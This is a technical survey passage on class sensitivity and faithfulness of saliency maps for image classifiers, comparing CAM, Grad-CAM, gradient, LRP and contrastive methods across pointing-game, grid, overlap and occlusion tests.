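*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test called the pointing game. The researchers choose an object class that appears in a photograph, whether or not the network would predict it, then compute its map and find the map's highest point. They count a hit if that point lies on an object of the class or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the percentage of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

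Many photographs have one large object in the middle, which makes the pointing game easy. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results for a difficult subset, in which the target's objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. They used two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO. The table gives their results for GoogLeNet, the only one of their three networks on which they could run CAM. The last row is their own contrastive method, c-MWP.

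| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| DeconvNet | 74.3% | 49.4% | 35.7% | 27.9% |
| LRP | 72.8% | 50.2% | 40.2% | 32.7% |
| Gradient map | 79.3% | 61.4% | 42.6% | 36.3% |
| CAM | 80.8% | 61.9% | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| c-MWP | 85.1% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 48.3% |

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, slightly blurred, scores almost the same as CAM, even on the photographs with distracting objects. This result is hard to reconcile with the usual claim that, of the two, only activation maps separate classes.

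However, the game uses only the highest point of each map. For "cat", maps of (4, 1, 0) and (4, 3.9, 0) both score a hit, although the second marks the dog almost as strongly as the cat. The tie therefore shows that the peaks of the two maps land on the target about equally often. The rest of the gradient map may still cover other objects.

A later comparison favours Grad-CAM. Rebuffi and colleagues played the game on VOC with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and gave each method its best layer.

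| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3% | 67.9% | 75.8% | 53.0% |
| Gradient | 83.9% | 70.3% | 86.6% | 66.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 82.3% | 86.6% | 74.0% |

On VGG-16 the gradient scores the same as Grad-CAM over all photographs and lower only on the difficult ones, as one would expect if its weakness is marking other objects. The gap may be larger when the gradient is taken at the pixels, because the table reports the gradient at its best layer, which may not be the input. Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient at the pixels of VGG-16 and got 56.8% on the difficult photographs, though they had fine-tuned the network separately.

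Guided backpropagation produces maps that hardly change with the target, yet on ResNet-50 it hits the right object in about two thirds of the difficult cases. A map that ignores the target can hit only one of two objects that lie apart. On VOC, however, a hit can fall anywhere inside a rectangle around the object, and the rectangles of a rider and a horse overlap, so a single point can hit both. A score well above the image-centre baseline is therefore poor evidence of class sensitivity.

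A map can also miss the target object because of what the classifier learned. Zhang and colleagues show one picture where the map for "sink" peaks on the tap and another where the map for "skis" peaks on the ski poles. They count both as failures and attribute them to the objects often appearing together. But if the network learned to use taps as evidence for sinks, a faithful map should mark the tap.

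Drawing boxes around objects is an even less suitable test of discrimination. On ImageNet, where most photographs contain one class, Zhang and colleagues gave each method the correct label and measured how often its box was wrong. The error was 41.6% for the gradient map, 48.1% for CAM and 57.0% for c-MWP, which had clearly won the pointing game. They explain that c-MWP usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object, while a good box has to cover all of it.

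#### Rejecting an absent class

In the original pointing game, the target is always in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues instead drew maps for the five classes that GoogLeNet scored highest, whether or not their objects were present. They rejected a class if the maximum of its map fell below a threshold, and counted the rejection as a hit if the class was absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%, the opposite of the order that Zhang and colleagues' results would suggest.

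The single percentage combines how well a method points at objects with how well it recognises that a class is absent. Zhang and colleagues needed about 116,000 maps for 40,137 COCO photographs, or roughly three classes per photograph. If Selvaraju and colleagues used similar photographs, at least two of the five classes were absent on average, and a method that rejected every class would have scored about 40% or more.

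The threshold also suits Grad-CAM better than c-MWP. The maximum of a Grad-CAM map tends to grow with the evidence for the class. c-MWP starts from the same total relevance for every class, so its maximum probably indicates little about whether the object is present. Selvaraju and colleagues did not report this test for a plain gradient map.

### Naming the class from its map

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people can tell which class a map explains. They chose VOC photographs with exactly two labelled classes and drew a map for each class, using AlexNet and VGG-16. They showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked which of the two classes each map depicted. They collected nine answers per method for each of 90 image-class pairs.

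| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| DeconvNet | 53.33% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the difference of 16.79 percentage points between the first and last rows as an improvement due to Grad-CAM. A worker who guessed would be right half the time, as would one who saw the same map for both classes and gave the same answer twice. Guided backpropagation scored slightly below that level, perhaps by chance, and Guided Grad-CAM scored about 11 points above it.

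Each map received nine answers. If workers tended to agree about each map, the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of pairs (90) rather than the number of answers, and the standard error could be as large as five percentage points. People shown Guided Grad-CAM maps probably did better than guessing, but they still chose the wrong class in almost four of every ten cases.

The study does not compare a gradient map with an activation map, because the workers saw neither a plain gradient nor Grad-CAM alone. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, so its improvement over guided backpropagation must come from Grad-CAM fading out the other object, which helps people name the class. Outlines from a separate object detector would also do very well in this study.

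### Grids of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built images in which some regions could not have affected the score.

They start from an older test, the grid pointing game. It places four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, and takes only photographs that the network alone classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive value that a map for the class of cell $i$ gives to pixel $p$, the score is the share of these values that falls inside the cell:

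$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{grid}} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one 0.25. Unlike the original pointing game, this score takes account of the whole map.

The network processes the whole grid at once, so every cell can affect every logit. In one example, two cells contain dogs of different breeds. Occluding either dog changes the logit of the first breed, so a faithful map for that breed marks both dogs and loses points for marking the second.

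Rao and colleagues built a disconnected grid, in which each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. No pixel outside the target's cell can affect the target's logit, so any mark there must be an error. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to test whether a method marks the class's features even where they have no effect on the logit.

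They computed 2,000 maps per method for each grid, on VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

| Method | Connected grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, at the pixels | Poor, with positive values nearly as likely outside the cell as inside | Near-perfect |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients, at the last convolutional layer | Very good, comparable to Grad-CAM | Near-perfect |
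| Grad-CAM, at the last convolutional layer | Good | Worse, because it also marks the repeated class |

Grad-CAM fails the disconnected test because its averaged gradient gives every cell the same channel weights, including the three cells where the gradient is zero. A photograph of the same class in the opposite corner activates the same channels, so the map marks it too. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also use one weight per channel and fail for the same reason. Layer-CAM avoids this error because it weights each activation by the gradient at its own location.

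This is the clearest evidence that Grad-CAM can mark pixels that have no influence on the score. It matters mainly for networks that treat positions differently, such as the models Rao and colleagues mention that learn to rely on a fixed part of the image. In ordinary ResNets, averaging the gradient changes nothing.

The disconnected grid is also easy to pass for methods that send a signal back to the pixels, because the signal cannot travel along a missing connection. Guided backpropagation gets an almost perfect score even though it ignores the class. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the study, Rao, Böhle and Schiele call a good score necessary but not sufficient, because the test cannot check the marks inside the target's cell.

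The extended study covers seven networks and adds LRP, with a signed rule in the fully connected layers and the z-plus rule in most convolutional ones. This version scored well on the connected grid even at the pixels, which agrees with Sixt and colleagues, who found that such a mixture lets the target change the strength of whole regions. But the score fell sharply when the convolutional layers gave positive contributions little or no extra weight. Rao and colleagues suggest that dropping negative contributions carries the signs from the last layer down to the pixels, so the good score may be weak evidence about the layers in between. They also show that rewriting a network in an equivalent form can make LRP give high values to pixels that have no influence on the logit.

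#### The same layer for both kinds of map

Comparisons between gradient maps and Grad-CAM usually change both the method and the layer. When Rao and colleagues applied all the methods at the last convolutional layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM on the connected grid. Grad-CAM did badly when they applied it at early layers. Much of the apparent advantage of activation maps therefore comes from the layer at which they are computed.

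Even in maps computed at the input pixels, the class signal may be present but hidden by noise. Rao and colleagues blurred the signed maps from integrated gradients with a wide Gaussian filter. On VGG-11, with a filter 257 pixels across on a grid 448 pixels wide, the blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM on the connected grid. The two methods also tended to succeed on the same images, and blurring raised the rank correlation between their scores from 0.34 to 0.80.

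In a photograph of a dog and a wolf, gradient times input marked both animals before blurring, but only the dog was positive afterward. Adding up signed values probably lets evidence for and against the class cancel, as in the three-location network. However, the blurred map is about as coarse as an activation map, so it loses the fine detail that people use gradients for.

On ResNet-18, blurring improved integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which recentres the values inside the network around zero and so makes the sign of each input nearly arbitrary. VGG-11 has no batch normalisation, and when they tested a version with it, the improvement from blurring disappeared.

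### Changing the target

The most direct test of class sensitivity compares maps of the same photograph for two different classes. Rebuffi and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class. For each photograph, they drew maps for the classes with the highest and lowest VGG-16 scores and computed the rank correlation between the two maps. They wanted a value near zero, because the lowest-scoring class is not in the picture and its map should be uninformative.

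Guided backpropagation gave correlations close to 1 between the maps for the two classes at every layer. Grad-CAM, gradient times input and a version of the gradient that sums the channels with their signs kept all gave negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that the network has learned opposite relationships for the two classes, so what supports one counts against the other. A negative correlation then accurately reflects the network and is no worse than zero. A correlation of zero is ambiguous, because two maps of unrelated noise would also produce it.

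A high correlation can also be misleading, because both maps leave the background blank and this agreement raises the correlation. In the three-location network, the CAMs for "cat" and "dog" are (4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0). Their rank correlation is 0.5, even though each is strongest on the correct animal.

#### Overlap between the two likeliest classes

In the revised version of *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer use a more demanding pair of classes: the two that the network rates most likely for a photograph it classifies correctly. They draw a map for each class, keep the highest 5% of pixels in each map, and measure what percentage of those pixels the two maps share. Two random selections of this size would share about 5% of their pixels.

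For each method and network, the null hypothesis is that the median overlap is at least 50%. A small p-value is strong evidence that the median overlap is below half. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. The last row is the paper's own contrastive method, also called CASE.

| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolutional layer | DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer |
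|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Layer-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passes only on DenseNet-201, and only at one of the two layers. Williamson and colleagues conclude that many activation methods give nearly identical explanations whatever the class.

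The test does not fully support that conclusion. Failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it, so the p-value of 0.87 for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt is inconclusive. The p-values of 1 on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 are more informative, because a one-sided p-value that high means the overlaps are mostly above 50%. But overlaps of 60% would give the same result, and few people would call such maps nearly identical.

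The choice of classes is a more serious problem. Each photograph has a single label, and the two most likely classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, so their maps may rightly overlap. Williamson and colleagues write that maps for unrelated classes should differ more than maps for related ones, but their table pools all the pairs, so readers cannot tell justified overlap from a fault of the map.

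The choice of class pair probably also explains why Rebuffi and colleagues got a very different result for Grad-CAM on a similar network. The least likely class tends to have weights opposed to those of the predicted class, while the runner-up shares many of the predicted class's features. Neither test uses two classes whose objects are both in the picture, so neither covers the case of the cat and the dog.

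The 5% cut-off makes the test depend on a small area. ResNet-50's last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells, so 5% of the image is about two and a half cells. Two maps that cover the same dog can have a low overlap if one peaks on the head and the other on the back. Blank maps may also distort the result. The examples in *CASE* include Score-CAM maps on ResNet-50 that are identical or missing, yet Score-CAM passes the test on that network.

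The results for DenseNet-201 depend heavily on the layer. Fewer than 20 channels are active per class in the last convolutional layer, compared with about 1,050 in the final normalisation layer. Williamson and colleagues think the few active channels are highly specific to the class. They retrained the network five times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and the methods passed at the convolutional layer each time.

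A simpler explanation for part of this is the size of the last convolutional layer, which outputs only 32 channels in the standard DenseNet-201. These join nearly 1,900 others before the classifier. Few channels can be active in a layer that small, and a map made from them leaves out most of what determines the logit. The maps that pass the test may therefore be less faithful than those that fail.

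*CASE* compares only activation methods, so it cannot show whether a gradient map at the pixels would do better or worse.

### Covering the marked pixels

These comparisons between two targets do not measure faithfulness. A common test of faithfulness is to compare the map with the fall in the score when parts of the image are covered. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for 2,510 VOC photographs and found rank correlations of 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

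Grad-CAM had the highest correlation of these three, but all the correlations are low. Guided backpropagation's was only slightly lower, although its maps hardly depend on the target. In a photograph with one main object, any map that marks the object will agree with occlusion to some extent.

Williamson and colleagues covered the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map and measured how much the predicted class's softmax probability fell. Their results for VGG-19 can be compared with those of the overlap test.

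| Method, on VGG-19 | Overlap convincingly below 50% | Mean fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | No | 0.154 |
| Score-CAM | No | 0.147 |
| Ablation-CAM | No | 0.135 |
| Grad-CAM | No | 0.133 |
| CASE | Yes | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | 0.102 |

The two methods that passed the overlap test caused the smallest falls. (The text of *CASE* lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods with larger falls than CASE, but its table shows the opposite.) The differences between CASE, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM are not statistically significant. Layer-CAM did significantly better than CASE, although it failed the overlap test.

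Williamson and colleagues suggest that features shared by several classes can affect the probability more than features unique to one. This is plausible with 1,000 classes. For example, fur raises the scores for terrier and poodle above those for every kind of vehicle, so covering it can greatly lower the terrier's probability, even though fur does not help a network choose between the two dogs.

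A photograph with a patch missing is unlike anything in the training set, so the network may react to the patch as well as to the loss of evidence, which is a weakness of this test. The methods differed less on the other three networks. Of those three, only ConvNeXt showed significant differences, with CASE causing larger falls than Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.

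## Contrastive maps: why this class rather than that one

In the three-location network, erasing the dog lowers the "cat" logit from 5/3 to 4/3, because the dog's fur counts toward "cat". But it lowers the "dog" logit more, from 5/3 to 1/3, so the softmax probability of "cat" rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The dog's pixels therefore raise the "cat" score but count against choosing "cat" over "dog".

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish the questions "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?" in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*. A map computed from a single logit addresses the first question, while a contrastive map addresses the second by explaining the target's score relative to the scores of other classes.

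Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), argue that people who ask for an explanation of a classification usually want to know why the network chose this class rather than another. In their example, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for "black-footed albatross". Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. Blurring the pixels with negative values in the albatross map should have raised the probability of "albatross", but it fell below 0.05. When they did the same with a contrastive version of Grad-CAM, the probability rose to 0.835.

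### The gradient of the softmax probability

The simplest way to make a map contrastive is to start the backward pass at the softmax probability instead of the logit. Wang and Wang show that this gives the target's map minus a weighted average of the maps for all other classes. The derivation starts from the derivative of the softmax, which Lerma and Lucas (2023) work out in full in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Let $c$ be the target class, $s$ any other class and $x$ a pixel value or a feature-map cell.

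1. Raising the target's logit raises its probability at the rate $P_c(1 - P_c)$. Raising the logit of class $s$ lowers the target's probability at the rate $P_c P_s$.
2. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c(1-P_c)\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - P_c \sum_{s \neq c} P_s \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x}$$

3. The probabilities of the other classes add up to $1 - P_c$. Dividing each by this total gives weights that add up to one, which are a softmax over the other classes alone:

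$$\alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1-P_c} = \frac{\exp S_s}{\sum_{k \neq c} \exp S_k}$$

4. Replacing $P_s$ by $(1-P_c)\,\alpha_s$ gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c(1-P_c)\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s \frac{\partial S_s}{\partial x}\right)$$

The factor in front of the bracket is the same for every pixel, so rescaling the map removes it. The bracket compares the target class mainly with the other classes that score highest for that photograph.

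In the small network, the factor is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the dog is the only other class. The derivative of the cat's probability is 1/4 for the ears, −1/4 for the muzzle and 0 for the fur. Multiplying each derivative by its input and adding the products at each location gives 0.25 at the cat, −0.25 at the dog and 0 at the background.

A gradient map that takes absolute values turns this into (0.25, 0.25, 0), which marks both animals equally. The gradient map therefore still marks the dog when we switch from the logit to the probability. It does so because the dog counts against "cat", but readers can't tell this without the sign. Grad-CAM keeps the sign until its final ReLU, which leaves only the cat. Wang and Wang omit that ReLU so that readers can also see the evidence against the target.

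The same subtraction works for gradient times input and for HiResCAM's product of activations and gradients, because these maps are linear in the signal at the start of the backward pass. The relation is less exact for integrated gradients, because the probabilities, and therefore the weights $\alpha_s$, change along the path from the baseline to the image.

#### Shared evidence

The fur does not appear in the contrastive map, although it contributes more to the "cat" logit than anything else in the photograph. With only two classes, this is correct, because erasing all the fur leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.50.

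The fur no longer cancels completely when we add the earlier "car" class, whose logit is about 0.07. The weights for the target "cat" become 0.83 for "dog" and 0.17 for "car". Erasing the fur now lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.45 to 0.37, because fur helps the network rule out a car. In the bracketed term, the fur on each animal has a value of about 0.11, compared with 0.67 in the map for the logit. A feature may therefore be faint or unmarked in a contrastive map because the most likely classes share it, not because the network ignores it.

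#### Very confident predictions

When the target's probability is close to 1, the factor $P_c(1-P_c)$ is close to 0. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that Grad-CAM may work better with logits, and that methods that average gradients along a path may work better with probabilities. In exact arithmetic, rescaling would cancel a tiny common factor, but a computer may round the small numbers to zero.

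Starting from the log-odds, $\log \frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$, avoids the factor, because the gradient of the log-odds is exactly the bracket. Lerma and Lucas tried the logarithm of the probability and could barely see a difference in Grad-CAM's maps. This is expected because the gradient of the logarithm is the gradient of the probability multiplied by the constant $1/P_c$.

### Adding the same function to every logit

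In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) give a stronger reason to doubt maps of a single logit. They add an arbitrary function $g$ of the image to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $\exp g$, so every probability and the training loss stay the same for every image. But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of $g$, which can have any pattern. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". The gradient of the probability doesn't change, because the weights $\alpha_s$ add up to one and the gradient of $g$ cancels in the bracket.

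The argument also applies to activation maps, because CAM and Grad-CAM take their channel weights from a logit. Changing the fur weight by the same amount for "cat" and "dog" adds the same function to both logits, so the three networks in this table give identical probabilities for every photograph.

| Fur weight for both classes | CAM for "cat" | CAM for "cat" minus CAM for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
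| 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, −3, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 0) | (3, −3, 0) |
| 5 | (7, 4, 0) | (3, −3, 0) |

CAM separates the animals perfectly in the first network, but in the last it marks the dog more than half as strongly as the cat. All three networks make the same predictions, and the difference between the two maps is the same in each.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on a trained VGG-19. They summed the activations of all channels in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the network's probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM maps for a football, a maze and a dog moved to the top left corner when computed from the logit, but stayed where they were when computed from the probability.

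The move to the corner is somewhat surprising. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all locations, so the addition should raise every channel's weight by the same amount and brighten the places with the most total activity, wherever they are. HiResCAM would give a map confined to the corner, so the experiment may have used a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average. Either way, the addition changes the logit's map without changing the predictions.

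#### How arbitrary the logits of a trained network are

These examples are possible, but they don't show what ordinary training produces. Lerma and Lucas point out that minimizing the loss doesn't require a network to remove a common addition, because the loss doesn't depend on it. However, most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. In the final layer, the loss's updates to the weights of one channel add up to zero over the classes, so they don't change the part that the classes have in common, and weight decay gradually removes it.

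If this has gone far enough, each channel's weights sum to roughly zero across all classes. In a two-class network, fur would then lose its weight. With 1,000 classes, it can keep a positive weight for animals, balanced by negative weights for vehicles and buildings. An ordinary CAM on such a network is already slightly contrastive, because it compares the target with the average class. But a cat and a dog both have more fur than the average class, so the comparison doesn't remove fur from either map.

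Srinivas and Fleuret have another explanation for why logit gradients usually look sensible. One can treat the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised probability density over images of that class. The logit's gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class, whether or not they would distinguish it from other classes. They report that gradients became more structured and more explanatory when they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 so that this implicit density fitted real images better, and less so when they worsened the fit. The better fit lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. On this account, the gradient of a cat logit is informative about the appearance the network has learned to associate with cats, which is closer to answering "Why P?" than "Why P rather than Q?".

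### A replication on photographs of birds

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments with their own code. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and used the photographs for which the model gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two species, they made an ordinary Grad-CAM map and a contrastive one, both without the final ReLU. They then kept only the regions of the photograph where the map was positive, or only those where it was negative, and blurred the rest, changing the same number of pixels for both kinds of map.

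The table gives each species' average probability relative to the other one, so that the two add up to one for any given image.

| Regions left unblurred | First species, ordinary map | First species, contrastive map | Second species, ordinary map | Second species, contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Positive for that species | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
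| Negative for that species | 0.428 | 0.271 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The two maps differ most clearly for the second species. Its relative probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the positive regions of the ordinary map, and to 0.759 with those of the contrastive map, which reversed the network's preference on average. The ordinary map's negative regions should have lowered the probability but raised it to 0.402, while the contrastive map's negative regions lowered it to 0.199. Replacing the removed regions with zeros instead of blurring them gave nearly the same results for the positive regions, 0.469 and 0.761.

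Eriksson and colleagues also found that ordinary maps for the two species were much alike and differed mainly in strength, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. Contrastive maps must be nearly complementary when two classes hold almost all the probability. In the small network, the contrastive map for "dog" is exactly the one for "cat" with its signs reversed, so the second map adds no information.

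They object that the test is likely to favor a method derived from the probability over one derived from the logit, because it measures success by the probability. Another of their experiments shows the same effect. On nine ImageNet networks, they changed photographs slightly in the direction of each gradient. Following the logit's gradient worked best for raising the logit, while following the contrastive gradient worked best for raising the probability and also raised the accuracy.

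The objection is fair, but the bird results are still informative. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and it could easily have failed to predict the effect of blurring half the photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret also recommend probabilities or accuracy over logits for tests that remove pixels, because of their argument about common additions. The results are good evidence that contrastive Grad-CAM finds regions that affect the choice between two close species, but they don't show that ordinary Grad-CAM explains the logit poorly.

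The contrastive map's advantage mostly disappears when one species dominates. On photographs where the second species had a probability below 0.1, the first had a relative probability of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one, though there was almost no room for improvement. Keeping the negative regions still gave different results, 0.442 and 0.351 respectively. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that when the remaining probability is spread over many species, the maps for those species cancel one another in the weighted average. They also found that gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher logits, so the dominant class outweighs the others in the subtraction.

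They compared the weighted average with two simpler methods. Subtracting the plain mean of all other classes gave almost the same map as no subtraction, which they attributed to the tiny weight of each class. Final-layer weights that sum to about zero across classes would have the same effect, because the mean of the other classes would then be a small negative multiple of the target. Subtracting only the strongest competitor worked well for two classes but left out the third.

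#### Vision transformers

The evidence for transformers is weaker, because it consists of selected pictures. Eriksson and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes, and applied Grad-CAM to its late attention blocks. Most maps, ordinary or contrastive, bore no visible relation to the photograph. The researchers attribute this to how attention mixes information between tokens. Good examples were rare, and the best layer varied from image to image.

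They had more success with a version of attention rollout that multiplies the attention weights by the target's gradient. On a plate with both noodles and rice, it marked the noodles for one dish and the rice for the other even when it started from the logit. Starting from the probability instead added detail. In a photograph with one dominant dish and several others with probabilities of about 0.05, the two versions looked similar, as they did for the birds. The subtraction can sharpen a transformer map that already follows the image, but it can't repair one whose tokens no longer match their positions.

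### Contrast for methods that ignore the class

Contrast matters most for backward rules that use only positive weights, because their ordinary maps hardly change with the target. In the earlier example of three identical layers, the signals for "cat" and "dog" ended as (14, 13) and (13, 14). Subtracting the second from the first removes the much larger common part and leaves the class signal it hid, (1, −1).

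Excitation backpropagation, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts with a probability of 1 on the target's output unit. Each unit then divides its probability among the units below it, in proportion to their activations times the positive weights that connect them. The probability a unit receives is its marginal winning probability (MWP), the chance of reaching that unit by moving down through the network at random. Like the z-plus rule, the method leaves out negative weights.

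The contrastive version, c-MWP, creates a "not cat" signal by reversing the signs of the weights into the "cat" unit, then subtracts it from the "cat" signal. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) describes the effect as cancelling the units that win for both signals. Because the MWP is linear in the starting signal, one can subtract near the top of the network and send only the difference down to the pixels.

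In the small network, the "cat" signal gives 1/3 of its probability to ears and 2/3 to fur. The fur's share divides equally between the animals, so the MWP map is (2/3, 1/3, 0). When the signs are reversed, only the muzzle has a positive weight, so the "not cat" map is (0, 1, 0). Subtracting this from the MWP map gives (2/3, −2/3, 0).

The dog's value is negative only because the muzzle has a negative weight for "cat". If the network had learned a weight of 0 instead, no feature would count against "cat", and the map would still mark the dog for its fur. "Not cat" therefore means evidence against the cat, which may not include all the evidence for a dog.

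Gu and colleagues apply the same idea to LRP and try two ways of building the opposing signal. The first version of contrastive LRP, CLRP1, divides the target's score equally among all other classes and sends it back from them. The second, CLRP2, reverses the signs of the target's last weights, as c-MWP does. Both versions subtract the opposing map from the target's map and set negative values to zero:

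$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{opposing}})$$

LRP keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer, so the two maps have the same total and need no rescaling before the subtraction. Gu and colleagues consider this an advantage over c-MWP's approach, because a single noisy pixel could determine the scale when that approach is applied to other methods.

With the z-plus rule, the small network's LRP map for "cat" is (10/9, 5/9, 0). CLRP1 subtracts the map for "dog", (5/9, 10/9, 0), and keeps (5/9, 0, 0). CLRP2 subtracts (0, 5/3, 0) and keeps (10/9, 0, 0). Both mark only the cat. Setting negative values to zero makes the map easier to read but hides that the dog counts against the target.

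On photographs containing both zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP marked both animals whichever one was the target, while the contrastive versions marked only the target. Gu and colleagues say that these maps were also class-discriminative on many other photographs with several objects, though not always meaningful. They add that maps for similar classes remained similar.

Their measurements on 50,000 ImageNet photographs are less favourable. They found the highest point of each map, replaced a 9 × 9 pixel patch there with the dataset's average patch, and recorded how much the correct class's activation fell.

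| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The contrastive versions did best on AlexNet. On VGG-16, they improved only slightly on LRP, and guided backpropagation clearly beat them even though its maps barely depend on the class. The test measures only how well a method finds the most influential spot. That spot may well be a feature that many classes share, although Gu and colleagues treat the fall in activation as a measure of how discriminative a pixel is. The VGG-16 result is therefore a reason not to claim that contrastive LRP is more faithful, but it is weak evidence about whether contrastive LRP separates two animals.

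### The choice of rival classes

All these maps depend on which classes we compare with the target. Subtracting the CAM for "dog" from the CAM for "cat" gives (3, −3, 0), while subtracting the CAM for "car" gives (3.9, 0.9, 0). In the second map, the dog's fur counts as evidence for "cat" (0.9) because it makes a car less likely. Both maps are correct, but only the first distinguishes the cat from the dog.

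In the method from *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, the user chooses a contrast class Q. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) describe this method, Contrast-CAM, as backpropagating the loss between the predicted class P and Q to the last convolutional layer. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss with Q as the label, its gradient is the contrastive gradient for Q with the sign reversed. The map then shows what counts against Q relative to all the likely classes, and it compares P and Q alone only if P has nearly all the remaining probability.

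#### Finer-CAM

*Finer-CAM* (2025) argues that activation maps miss the details that separate similar classes because they explain only the target's logit, not because of how they compute the map. It instead explains a comparison between the target and similar classes, and it works with most CAM methods. It needs no images of the similar classes, since the classifier's weights for them are enough.

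The user can also choose what fraction $\gamma$ of the rival's logit to subtract from the target's, from 0 (the target's logit alone) to 1 (the full difference). The small network's map for "cat" against "dog" is then $(4 - \gamma,\; 1 - 4\gamma,\; 0)$.

| Strength γ | Map for "cat" | What remains of the fur's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 0.25 | (3.75, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
| 1 | (3, −3, 0) | 0 |

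A strength of 0.25 removes the dog's mark and keeps most of the evidence from the cat's fur, which is a useful compromise for someone who wants to find the cat. But the right strength depends on the network's weights, and at any strength below 1, adding the same function to every logit again changes the map.

#### CASE

*CASE* compares the target with the three classes that the network most often confuses with it, according to its errors on a validation set. It computes the gradient of each logit with respect to the last feature maps and averages the gradients of the three rivals. If $\gamma_u$ is the target's gradient and $\bar\gamma$ the average, it removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the direction of $\bar\gamma$:

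$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\gamma_u \cdot \bar\gamma}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

It then multiplies the feature maps by this remainder, adds them up and applies a ReLU.

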